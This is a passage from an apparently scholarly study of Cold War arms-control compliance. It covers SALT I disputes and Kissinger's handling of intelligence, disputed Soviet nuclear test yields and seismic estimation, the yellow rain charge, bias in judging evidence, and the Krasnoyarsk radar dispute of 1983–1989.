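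The documents show that Kissinger's office controlled this intelligence, that some holds lasted for months, and that officials who needed the information sometimes did not get it, but not that he was hiding violations. The committee did not describe the 1974 items in enough detail to tell whether any revealed a breach. It said that nobody approached the president personally about the holds, but Kissinger might have told him. The 1974 items came off hold about three weeks after Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on the outline of SALT II at Vladivostok. Kissinger may have been protecting the summit, or he may have been preparing for the special session on compliance, which began soon afterwards.

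### Détente and its opponents

Kissinger had strong reasons to protect the agreements, whatever he did with the intelligence. He told members of Congress in 1972 that SALT "does not stand alone", a remark quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited*. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter of a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, describes an arms deal as part of Nixon and Kissinger's strategy of détente. Announcing that the Soviets had cheated would have cast doubt on that strategy and on the judgement of the men who had negotiated with them. From September 1973 until November 1975 Kissinger, the agreements' main architect, was both secretary of state and national security adviser, which gave him great influence over whether anyone found a violation.

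Senator Henry Jackson, a leading Democratic critic of détente, was holding hearings on compliance in early 1975. Kissinger told Ford that Jackson was using loopholes in the first agreement to build a case against the Vladivostok deal. The SS-19 was particularly awkward because Melvin Laird, as defense secretary, had told Jackson in writing that the Soviets could enlarge their light missiles by only about 30 per cent, a limit the Soviets had never accepted. To defend the SS-19 as legal, the administration had to admit that this assurance to Congress had been worthless. Ford remarked at the March meeting that some of the arguments were "not very viable politically".

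Congress kept pressing the administration on compliance. In August 1975 the Senate's Committee on Armed Services (1975) reminded Kissinger that it had been asking him to testify since March. According to the memo *SALT Compliance*, the Pentagon prepared an unclassified account of both sides' complaints for Senator William Proxmire the following January, and officials suggested telling the Soviets about it when it went to Congress. Political pressure thus made a violation more damaging to admit but also harder to keep quiet about.

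The 1976 presidential campaign made both problems worse. The historian David Tal describes Kissinger as SALT's last advocate in the administration after Ford dismissed Schlesinger in November 1975. Ronald Reagan attacked détente in his challenge to Ford for the Republican nomination, and in March Ford stopped using the word. Jackson was running for the Democratic nomination. An admission of Soviet cheating would have helped both Reagan and Jackson. However, most of the available internal documents predate the campaign, so one can only guess how it affected any particular complaint.

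### The argument over private complaints

The State Department published its 1979 report while President Jimmy Carter was asking the Senate to approve SALT II, so it had an interest in showing that the private channel worked. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that in every case the Soviets had stopped the practice or new information had eased American concerns. That is a generous description of the SS-19 dispute, since the Soviets kept the missile and the United States wrote it into the next treaty.

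Buchheim thought privacy helped because the Soviets would tolerate the word "cheating" in a closed meeting but not "out in the street". Graybeal said privacy let the two sides clear up ambiguities before outsiders decided that the agreements were collapsing. The press did make serious mistakes. In 1975 it reported that the Soviets had tried to blind American satellites, perhaps with lasers, but intelligence analysts found that the satellites had detected large fires along broken gas pipelines.

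The critics were not persuaded. Laird, by then out of office, accused the Soviets in *Reader's Digest* of repeated and flagrant violations, although Graybeal thought he had stretched the facts considerably. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* emphasised that the final decision on a suspected breach lay with the president. Senator John Glenn feared that a government that had spent millions of dollars promoting a treaty would hesitate to report problems with it. Graybeal replied that such a government would want to raise problems early, because an unresolved complaint would do the treaty more harm.

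Graybeal was right about the incentive, but the record supports Glenn too. The Soviets first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, but the United States did not raise it in the commission until early 1975. McCrory explained that the CIA had needed time to measure the missile, and Graybeal said officials had then disagreed about how to approach the issue. Graybeal insisted the United States had not been hesitant while he was commissioner, but he was one of the people nobody had told about the 1973 silo report.

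Congress had little chance of checking how officials handled possible violations. Six committees received records of any understandings that the commission reached, but they did not see the minutes of the interagency group that prepared the president's options, so they could more easily learn how a complaint had ended than why officials had decided against making one. Muskie worried that the public, after hearing specific charges of cheating followed by general assurances that everything was fine, was more likely to believe the charges.

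### Managing compliance or enforcing it

This argument resembles a later one among scholars of international law and politics. Abram and Antonia Chayes set out the managerial view in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that states usually intend to keep the agreements they sign, and that most breaches result from changed circumstances, unclear rules or a limited capacity to comply. Because punishment is costly and governments rarely use it, they favored exchanging information, clarifying the rules and helping the other side comply.

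George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply with most treaties simply because most treaties require little of them. They called an agreement "deep" if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can usually gain by cheating, and the larger the punishment needed to deter it. Suppose a state expects to be caught and punished half the time. If cheating gains it 2 points, any penalty above 4 will deter it. If a deeper agreement raises the gain to 10, the penalty must exceed 20.

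The SALT I disputes fit much of the managerial account. The text was unclear about the SA-5 radar and did not address the size of the SS-19. The Soviets themselves admitted that they were late in dismantling, blamed technical problems and accepted a remedy. The United States changed its silo shelters without having to admit wrongdoing, which would have been harder if the Soviets had accused it in public. Buchheim said that the commission spent most of its time on how to implement the agreements and little on alleged violations, which is how Chayes and Chayes thought such a body should work.

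But Downs and his colleagues can explain the same record. The Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union carry on with most of the missile modernisation it wanted. When the United States sought a limit that would have stopped the SS-19, the Soviets refused. Graybeal himself doubted that they would sign any agreement they would have to break to reach their military goals. They may therefore have complied more because the agreement required little of them than because the commission worked well. The Soviets may have stopped the SA-5 tests because the Americans complained, or because they had learned what they needed.

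The ABM Treaty was more restrictive, since it ruled out a national missile defence, and the two governments did not rely on discussion alone to uphold it. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, told the senators that the Soviets were developing missile defences that they could build much faster than their existing system around Moscow. He thought they wanted to deter the United States from abandoning the treaty and to be ready if either side did. The commission's private talks thus took place alongside an implicit threat of retaliation. The treaty's most serious compliance dispute, over a radar at Krasnoyarsk, did not begin until 1983.

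## Soviet nuclear test yields and "yellow rain": bias in judging evidence

In the 1980s the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons above an agreed size and of supplying fungal poisons, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia. Many scientists outside the government came to think that neither violation had happened. In both cases the government claimed more than its evidence supported, but the same weaknesses in judging evidence can also lead governments to play it down. Officials who remember a false accusation also have a reason to keep quiet the next time they see signs of a violation.

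### Measuring a Soviet test from a distance

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear weapons tests to a yield of 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. From 1976 both governments said they were observing the limit, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. In the meantime, international law still required them not to defeat the treaty's purpose, as a programme of larger tests would have done. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the treaty allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993).

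American scientists relied mainly on P waves, compression waves that travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. They measured the waves at many stations and averaged the results into a magnitude, on a logarithmic scale where one unit means a tenfold difference in amplitude. They converted the magnitude into a yield using a formula fitted to earlier explosions of known size.

Those earlier explosions were American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep below Nevada absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the colder, older rock below the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs less. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore has a larger magnitude than one of the same yield in Nevada, and the Nevada formula overstates its yield. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when the formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test on an Alaskan island.

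Published formulas for the two sites show how large the error could be. For big explosions in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give

log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95,

where Y is the yield in kilotons and m is the P-wave magnitude. For the south-western part of Shagan River, the area of Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union held its largest tests after 1976, Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, gives

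m = 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀ Y.

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a weapon of exactly 150 kilotons at Shagan River. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.48 + 0.79 × 2.176, or 6.20. An analyst who puts 6.20 into the Nevada formula gets a log yield of 1.25 × 6.20 − 4.95, or 2.80, and so estimates this lawful test at about 630 kilotons, more than four times its actual yield.

Analysts can deal with this by subtracting a correction from the magnitude before they use the Nevada formula. The result depends heavily on the size of the correction:

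| Correction to the magnitude | Estimated yield of the 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official figure from 1977, according to Evernden and Marsh | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's preferred figure for Kazakhstan | 173 kilotons |
| 0.5 | 150 kilotons |

The government kept its own formula classified, so these are not its actual estimates.

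When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow strongly rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for geology, but it recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data implied. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet explosion. That aim is reasonable for a military planner, but it made lawful tests near the limit likely to look like violations.

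It also made an innocent change in Soviet behaviour look like a violation. The largest Soviet tests had magnitudes of about 5.8 just after 1976, rising to 6.2 over the following years. On Sykes's formula, the yields rose from about 47 kilotons to the limit of 150. On the Nevada formula with a correction of 0.2, they rose from 112 kilotons, which was legal, to 355. A press article of about 1982, *U.S. Can't Tell if Russia Cheats on Test Ban*, reported that the Soviets had doubled the size of their tests after American scientists secretly changed their method. It added that intelligence experts suspected someone had leaked the change to the Kremlin.

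### The charge of "likely violation"

From 1981 until 1990 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the limit. The accusations relied on the small correction, which other methods contradicted. Evernden and Marsh compared P waves and Rayleigh waves from 33 Soviet tests. Rayleigh waves travel along the Earth's surface, and the deep hot rock that weakens P waves has little effect on them. Yields calculated from P waves with the Nevada formula were three to four times larger than those calculated from Rayleigh waves. The arrival times of P waves separately indicated a correction of about 0.45 for Kazakhstan.

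Even with that correction, the five largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh expected small seismological errors to explain the excess, but they had not yet shown this. Evernden had been arguing for a larger correction since the early 1970s, so he was not neutral. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had also found no evidence of Soviet cheating.

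Some tests would have appeared to break the limit even with a perfect correction. Measurements have random error, so about half of 150-kiloton tests will be measured above 150. Roughly ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, and so did a similar number of American tests measured by the same methods.

American officials told Congress that their estimates had a "factor-of-two" uncertainty, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Witnesses for the Defense Department treated the upper part of this range as room to cheat. But as van der Vink and Paine point out, a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or below, and would be just as likely to register above 600.

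In January 1986 the CIA adopted a new method that lowered American estimates of Soviet test yields by about 20 per cent. Gordon (1986) reports in *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon* that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, had opposed the change, arguing that seismic readings were not a sound basis for judging Soviet tests. Some Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but seismologists generally thought the excess was within the range of error. On Evernden and Marsh's formula, a 20 per cent cut amounts to an extra correction of only about 0.08, so the new estimates may still have been too high.

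The administration kept making the charge. In June 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency testified that the evidence for a likely violation had become stronger. Asked to explain, he said the United States considered a violation likely because it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He was treating a gap in American knowledge as evidence against the Soviet Union. The administration's public position was also more certain than the CIA's estimates supported, so it was overstating the evidence rather than playing it down.

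Later that year the two governments tested their methods together. Each exploded a device of between 100 and 150 kilotons at its own site while the other's scientists measured it there. The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, which used an electrical cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the wave indicated the yield. For the Soviet test on 14 September, Sykes cites press figures of 115 kilotons from the American team and 122 from the Soviet team. Both fitted the relationship between magnitude and yield that he and his colleagues had worked out for Shagan River. The official figures were still classified when he wrote in 1991. The test gave seismologists an explosion of known size to compare with earlier ones, though a single test could not show directly how large those had been.

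CORRTEX measured the American test in Nevada at roughly 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, although the State Department insisted that the test complied. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, the sort of instrument Washington had dismissed as unreliable, had measured it at 140 kilotons.

In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped alleging "likely" violations and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. Successful joint experiments led to the treaty's ratification that December, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). Sykes calculated that the largest underground explosion at Shagan River was a 193-kiloton test in July 1973, nearly three years before the limit took effect. His calculation rules out the tests of 300 kilotons or more that American officials had warned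 about, though not small breaches after the limit took effect.

### Yellow rain

The yellow rain charge rested on much weaker physical evidence. From the mid-1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos, many of whom had fought on the American side in the region's wars, described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that made people ill and sometimes killed them. Similar reports came from Cambodia and Afghanistan. In September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of attacks with trichothecenes, a group of fungal toxins. Washington accused the Soviet Union of supplying them to its allies. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans toxin weapons and their transfer to other states, so the charge, if true, meant a serious violation.

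The physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia. A university laboratory found trichothecene toxins in it and in a few later samples, but the US Army's own laboratory and Britain's chemical defence establishment at Porton Down examined dozens of samples and found none. Fungi produce these toxins in nature, so a trace of them would not prove an attack.

The yellow material turned out to be mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to help carry the poison into the lungs. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Thomas Seeley, a specialist on bees, thought the material was bee excrement. Many of the pollen grains were hollow, as they are after bees digest them, and they came from plants that grow in the region. Asian honeybees leave their nests in large groups to defecate and can cover an area in yellow drops. Meselson and Seeley walked into such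 a shower in Thailand in 1984.

The refugees' testimony was harder to dismiss, but interviewers had mostly sought out people who already claimed to have seen an attack, and a US government team that investigated in Thailand from 1983 to 1985 could not confirm the accounts it checked. Some refugees may have linked real deaths, from disease or ordinary weapons, to yellow spots they noticed around the same time. The bee explanation does not rule out the use of chemical weapons in Laos, and a few analysts still believe they were used. The United States has never withdrawn the charge. But nobody has recovered a weapon that delivered the toxins, and later research on the Soviet germ weapons programme found that it had not manufactured them.

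### Bias in both directions

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, distinguished unmotivated from motivated bias. Unmotivated bias comes from expectations and mental shortcuts. An official who expects the Soviet Union to cheat may see cheating in an ambiguous reading, even if he would rather find compliance. Motivated bias comes from wanting a conclusion to be true, perhaps because the alternative would threaten a policy or a career. In principle, a change in the official's interests should change only motivated beliefs.

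The early overestimates of Soviet yields look largely unmotivated, because analysts used the formula they had, which came from Nevada. The choice of a small correction in 1977 was more deliberate, but caution about underestimating an enemy can explain it. Without considering motives, it is harder to explain why the charge persisted after the CIA changed its method. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed further limits on testing, and doubts about verification gave them a reason to delay. Shortly after leaving the Pentagon in 1988, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense wrote that some officials liked CORRTEX because it was useless for monitoring a complete test ban, so discussing it took time away from negotiating one.

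Van der Vink and Paine quote him to support their argument that opponents of a test ban misused the science. They wanted a ban, so their account of their opponents' motives deserves some caution. They also allege more than bias. An official who believes a weak charge because it suits him is biased, while one who makes the charge knowing it is weak is misleading the public, but the two officials may make identical public statements.

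Opponents of the treaty accused the other side of a similar fault. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the Carter administration adopted the 1977 correction rather than challenge the Soviet Union, so that tests of about 300 kilotons, which had appeared to violate the treaty, were judged compliant. Carter had a motive to excuse the Soviets because he was seeking a complete test ban, but the correction was scientifically justified and, if anything, too small.

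Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that major intelligence failures are due mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. The administration's response to the CIA's new method fits this description, although Betts was writing mostly about failures to foresee attacks and setbacks in war.

### Experiments on reading an adversary

Theories of international relations often assume that a state can show good faith through a "costly signal", a step that a state planning to cheat would be unwilling to take. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested how people interpret such signals. They ran two survey experiments on members of the American public, using the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. People who least needed reassurance were the most likely to revise their beliefs. The signals therefore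 drove opinions further apart, whereas the usual theory predicts that good evidence will bring them together.

People's judgement of a message can depend as much on who sent it as on what it says. In the 1980s the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger asked passers-by in California about a proposal for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When told it came from President Reagan, about 90 per cent thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides equally. The figure was 80 per cent for those told it came from unnamed analysts, and 44 per cent for those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Some of this gap may be sensible, since a rival is more likely to propose terms that suit itself.

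Laboratory games have produced a similar result. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled two states that distrust each other and can each take a risk to signal that they are peaceful. When researchers had people play a version of this game, these signals increased cooperation, but players cooperated much less often than the model predicted. Whether reassurance worked depended heavily on how much the players trusted each other at the start.

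All three lines of research tested friendly gestures, not evidence of cheating, and most of the people involved had no responsibility for a treaty. The research suggests that people give too little weight to evidence against what they already believe, but it does not show how strongly this affects professional analysts. Analysts know more and have colleagues to correct them, but they may have more to lose from changing their minds.

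### Two analysts and one report

People can also disagree about the same evidence when neither of them is biased. Bayes's rule, the standard method for updating a belief, makes this clear:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

Suppose a Soviet test was either a legal 150 kilotons or an illegal 300. Seismologists correct properly for geology and estimate the yield at 240 kilotons, with the factor-of-two random error that officials described to Congress. That estimate is about twice as likely if the test was 300 kilotons as if it was 150, a likelihood ratio of about 2.

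| | Trusting analyst | Suspicious analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation before the report | 20% | 80% |
| Odds before | 1 to 4 | 4 to 1 |
| Odds after | 1 to 2 | 8 to 1 |
| Chance of a violation after the report | 33% | 89% |

Both analysts have treated the report correctly, and they still disagree. Their disagreement is reasonable if their starting beliefs came from an honest reading of the Soviet record. An analyst is biased if he or she adjusts the likelihood ratio to get a preferred answer. For example, the trusting analyst could dismiss the report as meaningless and keep his estimate at 20 per cent, while the suspicious analyst could treat the reading as five times as likely from an illegal test as from a legal one and raise hers to 95 per cent.

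More evidence should eventually lead the analysts to agree, but only if the errors are independent. Ten separate readings of 240 kilotons from similar tests would each double the odds that the Soviets were testing at 300. Together they would multiply those odds by 1,024, enough to convince even the trusting analyst. But if all ten readings depend on the same mistaken correction for geology, they mostly repeat one error. The American case had this weakness to the extent that it relied on adding up tests measured in the same way.

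### Honest doubt and convenient doubt

How a person handles evidence is more useful to examine than his motive, which does not show whether he is wrong. An honest doubter applies the same standard whichever side it helps. Perle may have been right that seismic readings were a poor basis for judging Soviet tests, but he then needed strong evidence of another kind to allege a likely violation. Similarly, American officials were quick to allow for measurement error when CORRTEX put their own test above the limit, but much slower to do so for Soviet tests.

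People who sincerely doubt the evidence should also want the information that would settle the matter. The treaty required both sides to exchange data on past tests once they ratified it, which would have reduced the uncertainty that senators gave as a reason not to ratify. In 1979 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for a seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, but the United States then withheld the equipment under controls it had imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. In the doubters' favor, Soviet figures that nobody could check would have been of limited value, and the Reagan administration insisted on the on-site measurements that helped resolve the dispute.

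Conclusions that go against a person's interests or loyalties deserve extra weight. Livermore had an institutional interest in continued testing, yet it found no evidence that the Soviets had cheated. William Casey, the CIA's director in 1986, was a hardliner who wanted Reagan to repudiate the second strategic arms treaty, yet his agency adopted a method that weakened the case against Moscow.

### What a false accusation costs

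How sure a government should be before making an accusation depends on how much harm a false one would do. Suppose a correct accusation gains 1 point, a false one loses 2, and silence scores 0. The government should speak only if it thinks the chance of a violation is above two-thirds, so the suspicious analyst, at 89 per cent, would advise an accusation and the trusting one would not. If a false accusation loses 10 points, the threshold rises to 91 per cent, and even the suspicious analyst should recommend silence. A muted response may therefore reflect fear of error, although an official who wants silence for other reasons can exaggerate that fear.

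The harm done by the yield dispute is hard to separate from that done by the wider quarrel over nuclear testing. The accusation of Soviet cheating helped keep the treaty unratified, but many officials did not want further limits anyway. Sykes (1987), in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons*, argued that Soviet compliance had restrained the development of new warheads, a benefit Americans could not appreciate while their government was telling them the Soviets were probably cheating. A state that is accused even when it complies also has less reason to keep complying.

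A false charge can also make a true one less believable. During the yellow rain dispute, the Soviet Union was secretly running a large germ weapons programme, which violated the same convention that Washington accused it of breaking with fungal toxins. But because the United States had apparently mistaken bee droppings for a Soviet weapon, it was less able to persuade sceptics of its other suspicions, including its correct ones about the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk.

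## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1989

While the United States was pressing its weak case on yellow rain, it also accused the Soviet Union of a violation that proved to be real. In July 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did not allow one. The Reagan administration announced the finding within months. The Reagan and Bush administrations kept demanding that the Soviets tear the radar down until Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to do so in 1989.

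### Why the treaty restricted where radars could stand

A national missile defence, which the treaty banned, needs interceptor missiles, launchers, and radars to track incoming warheads. A country could secretly build and store the missiles and launchers, then deploy them fairly quickly. But large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, fill enormous buildings. Koch and colleagues note that the Soviet ones took about five to seven years to build and were impossible to hide from satellites. By restricting these radars, the treaty gave each side years of warning if the other began preparing a national defence.

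Both sides also wanted large radars to warn of an attack, so the treaty allowed new warning radars, but only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. Such a radar can detect approaching missiles, but it cannot follow them as they fly over the country or guide interceptors towards them. Radars for tracking objects in space could be built anywhere. American negotiators had asked for the right to approve these, and then for advance notice of them, but the Soviets refused both.

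The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed north-east across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*. Its receiver building was about 500 feet long and 270 feet high.

The Soviet Union probably chose the site for practical reasons. Its warning network had a gap to the north-east. Former Soviet officials say they first considered Norilsk, in the far north, where a radar would have been legal, but frozen ground and poor transport would have made construction difficult and expensive. They knew that Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty and expected the Americans to treat the violation as a technicality. The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar closed the last gap in the network. Pentagon officials suspected that it was meant to direct a national missile defence. Twenty senators made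 the same argument in a letter attached to the *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, pointing out that a site so far inland lost at least six minutes of warning. The lost time is a fair objection to the early-warning explanation, but Podvig and Woolf judge the radar unsuitable for directing a defence.

### From discovery to accusation

The Soviets had probably started building the radar in 1981 or 1982, so American intelligence missed it for a year or more. A few months after finding it, the United States raised it privately in the Standing Consultative Commission. A press article, *Soviet ABM Breakout*, soon described the radar and called it the most clear-cut violation of the treaty to date. In January 1984, in its first compliance report to Congress, the administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation. It dropped the qualification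 a year later.

The Soviet delegation replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and that nobody could judge its compliance until it was operating. Waiting until then would have defeated the purpose of the rule, which was to provide warning before a radar was ready. The space-tracking claim did not fit the radar's design. Its face was angled towards the horizon, so it could not track Soviet spacecraft during launch or landing and would only occasionally detect satellites in higher orbits. Soviet representatives eventually conceded in the commission that it was poorly suited to space tracking.

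Soviet officials were franker in private. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward. The National Security Archive has published his note. According to a State Department *Editorial Note*, the Soviet diplomat Viktor Karpov admitted to an American official over lunch in August 1988 that the radar was in the wrong place.

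In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who was trying to open up secret military sites, took three Democratic members of the House of Representatives to see the Krasnoyarsk radar. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, reports that the group took over 1,000 photographs and that nobody tried to stop them. The congressmen rejected the Soviet claim that the radar was for space tracking, but they also thought it ill-suited to directing a missile defence. They considered it a warning radar that was not yet complete enough to count as a violation. Their conclusions undermined both governments' accounts. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the tour might be a way of acknowledging a mistake without saying so.

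### Why Washington did not stay silent

The United States could describe this violation without revealing much about how it had detected the radar. Both governments openly relied on satellites, and the case rested on the radar's location and the direction it faced. Washington could announce those facts and still keep its images secret. The CIA did not release even a censored version of its imagery report on the construction until 2011. The Soviets could not move or hide the radar once they knew the Americans had seen it.

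The treaty's text was also clear. In the SS-19 dispute of the 1970s, the United States relied on a definition that the Soviets had never accepted. This time both sides had agreed to the rule and understood what the argument was about. The treaty had no other members who might copy the violation if they heard of it, which is the danger that Carnegie and Carson say can justify secrecy.

Reagan's officials were less attached to the ABM Treaty than Kissinger, who had helped negotiate it and had much to lose if it failed. In March 1983, four months before the radar's discovery, Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a national missile defense plan that was incompatible with the treaty. A Soviet violation gave him an answer to SDI's opponents. In 1988 he instructed American delegates not to accept any joint statement suggesting that the treaty was "working effectively". By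 then silence would also have been politically damaging at home, since the House had voted unanimously, and the Senate overwhelmingly, that the radar was a violation.

### Linking new treaties to an old violation

The administration took longer to agree on what to do about the radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* described three approaches in 1985. Pentagon officials wanted the United States to commit "offsetting violations." The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to refuse new agreements until the Soviets had settled the old charges, a policy known as linkage. The State Department put more emphasis on writing clearer treaties.

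Reagan linked new arms control agreements to Soviet compliance, at least in words. In March 1987 he called compliance "an essential prerequisite for future arms control agreements". Nine months later, with the radar still standing, he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. In August 1988 his administration told the Soviets that the radar made it impossible to conclude either START, the treaty then under negotiation to cut long-range forces, or an agreement on defences and space weapons.

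Meanwhile Gorbachev's government made a series of offers:

| Date | Soviet offer |
|---|---|
| October 1985 | Stop building at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work on its radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in Britain |
| October 1987 | Halt construction for a year |
| 1988 | Remove the radar's equipment but keep the buildings, if both sides promised not to leave the ABM Treaty |
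| September 1988 | Turn the site into an international centre for peaceful space research |
| September 1989 | Dismantle the radar without conditions |

The United States would accept only the last. It said that its radar work at Thule and Fylingdales was lawful because it was modernising radars that predated the treaty, though Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit.

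In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar was a "clear violation". He said it had taken the leadership time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman calls this claim dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed a memo two years earlier on how to bargain over the radar. But blaming the military and an earlier government let Gorbachev's ministers admit the breach without taking responsibility for it.

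Demolition went more slowly than Washington hoped. In 1990 the Bush administration quietly decided not to hold up START as long as the Soviets accepted its terms for eliminating the radar and made reasonable progress. Bush and Gorbachev signed START in 1991. The following year, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States agreed in principle that Russia could turn what was left into a furniture factory. By February 1993 the receiver building was down from 19 storeys to five. American officials later reported no sign of the factory, and satellite photographs from 2017 show that the radar is completely gone.

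Linkage is difficult to sustain because the enforcer has to give up an agreement it may also want. It works only if the violator wants the new treaty more than the violation and believes the enforcer will hold out. The INF Treaty gave Gorbachev good reason to doubt that the United States would hold out. The threat over START was more believable because it did not depend only on the president. American officials reportedly told the Soviets that the Senate might not approve START while the radar dispute was unresolved.

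### Pressure or Gorbachev's own aims

The American government said in a 1990 report, quoted in Christopher Ford's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), that its "uncompromising demand for strict adherence" was producing results. Koch and colleagues largely agree, and rank American persistence as a more important factor than Gorbachev's rise to power. But they also found that the United States had threatened few consequences. In May 1986 Reagan stopped observing the limits of the unratified SALT II agreement and sped up a cruise missile programme, but he did so in response to Soviet violations in general, not to the radar in particular. Koch and colleagues found no evidence that officials had even considered economic sanctions.

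The timing suggests that Gorbachev mattered a great deal. The Soviets offered nothing before he took office in March 1985. The consultative commission never made progress, although the United States had raised the radar there eight times by the summer of 1988. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, lower military spending and more control over his armed forces. The Soviets also had less to lose by giving up the radar, because work had stopped, the weather had damaged it, and American officials thought it was still three or four years from operating.

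Yet Gorbachev's senior officials planned to ask for something in return for removing the radar, according to the memo that Shevardnadze signed in November 1987, translated in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. They hoped to trade the radar for concessions on Thule and Fylingdales. As a last resort, they would remove its equipment if both countries promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, which would have constrained SDI. An American government that cared less about the radar might have accepted one of these deals and left the buildings standing.

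Gorbachev's aims therefore explain why the Soviets were willing to concede anything, and American persistence helps explain why they got so little in exchange. Nobody knows whether the same persistence would have worked on his predecessors, who had only about 20 months to respond before he took power. The case is also weak evidence of what publicity achieves on its own, because the United States combined public accusations with private talks at the highest level. In the case of the Soviet germ weapons programme, the United States relied at first on private talks with Gorbachev's government.

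### Why the United States stayed in the treaty

In July 1988 Reagan's advisers debated whether to call the radar a "material breach", the legal finding that would have entitled the United States to suspend the treaty or leave it. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show that they disagreed. The Defense Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the CIA's director, William Webster, thought the radar met the definition. Frank Carlucci, the defense secretary, warned that if Reagan did not make the declaration, no future president would. Edwin Meese, the attorney general, answered the argument that the Soviets had stopped building by saying that a burglar who climbs in through a window and out again has still committed a crime.

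The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed declaring the radar a material breach. General Robert Herres said there could be no material breach until the radar was switched on. John Whitehead, the deputy secretary of state, thought diplomacy was working and that the Soviets could abandon the treaty more quickly than the Americans could. Paul Nitze, by then an arms control adviser, said the declaration would have no practical benefit and would anger the allies. A staff paper that Powell, the national security adviser, had sent to Reagan noted that no agency was proposing to suspend any part of the treaty. Declaring a material breach and then doing nothing might look weak, and might also prompt Congress to pass laws keeping the United States in the treaty, which could restrict SDI.

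Reagan compromised. After a formal review of the treaty in August, the United States said it would "have to consider" declaring a material breach (statement reproduced in Federation of American Scientists, 1988). Reagan also ordered the Pentagon to prepare possible responses by 1 November, a week before the presidential election. On 18 January 1989, two days before he left office, he wrote in his diary that there was no time left to change the charge to a material breach, according to another State Department *Editorial Note*.

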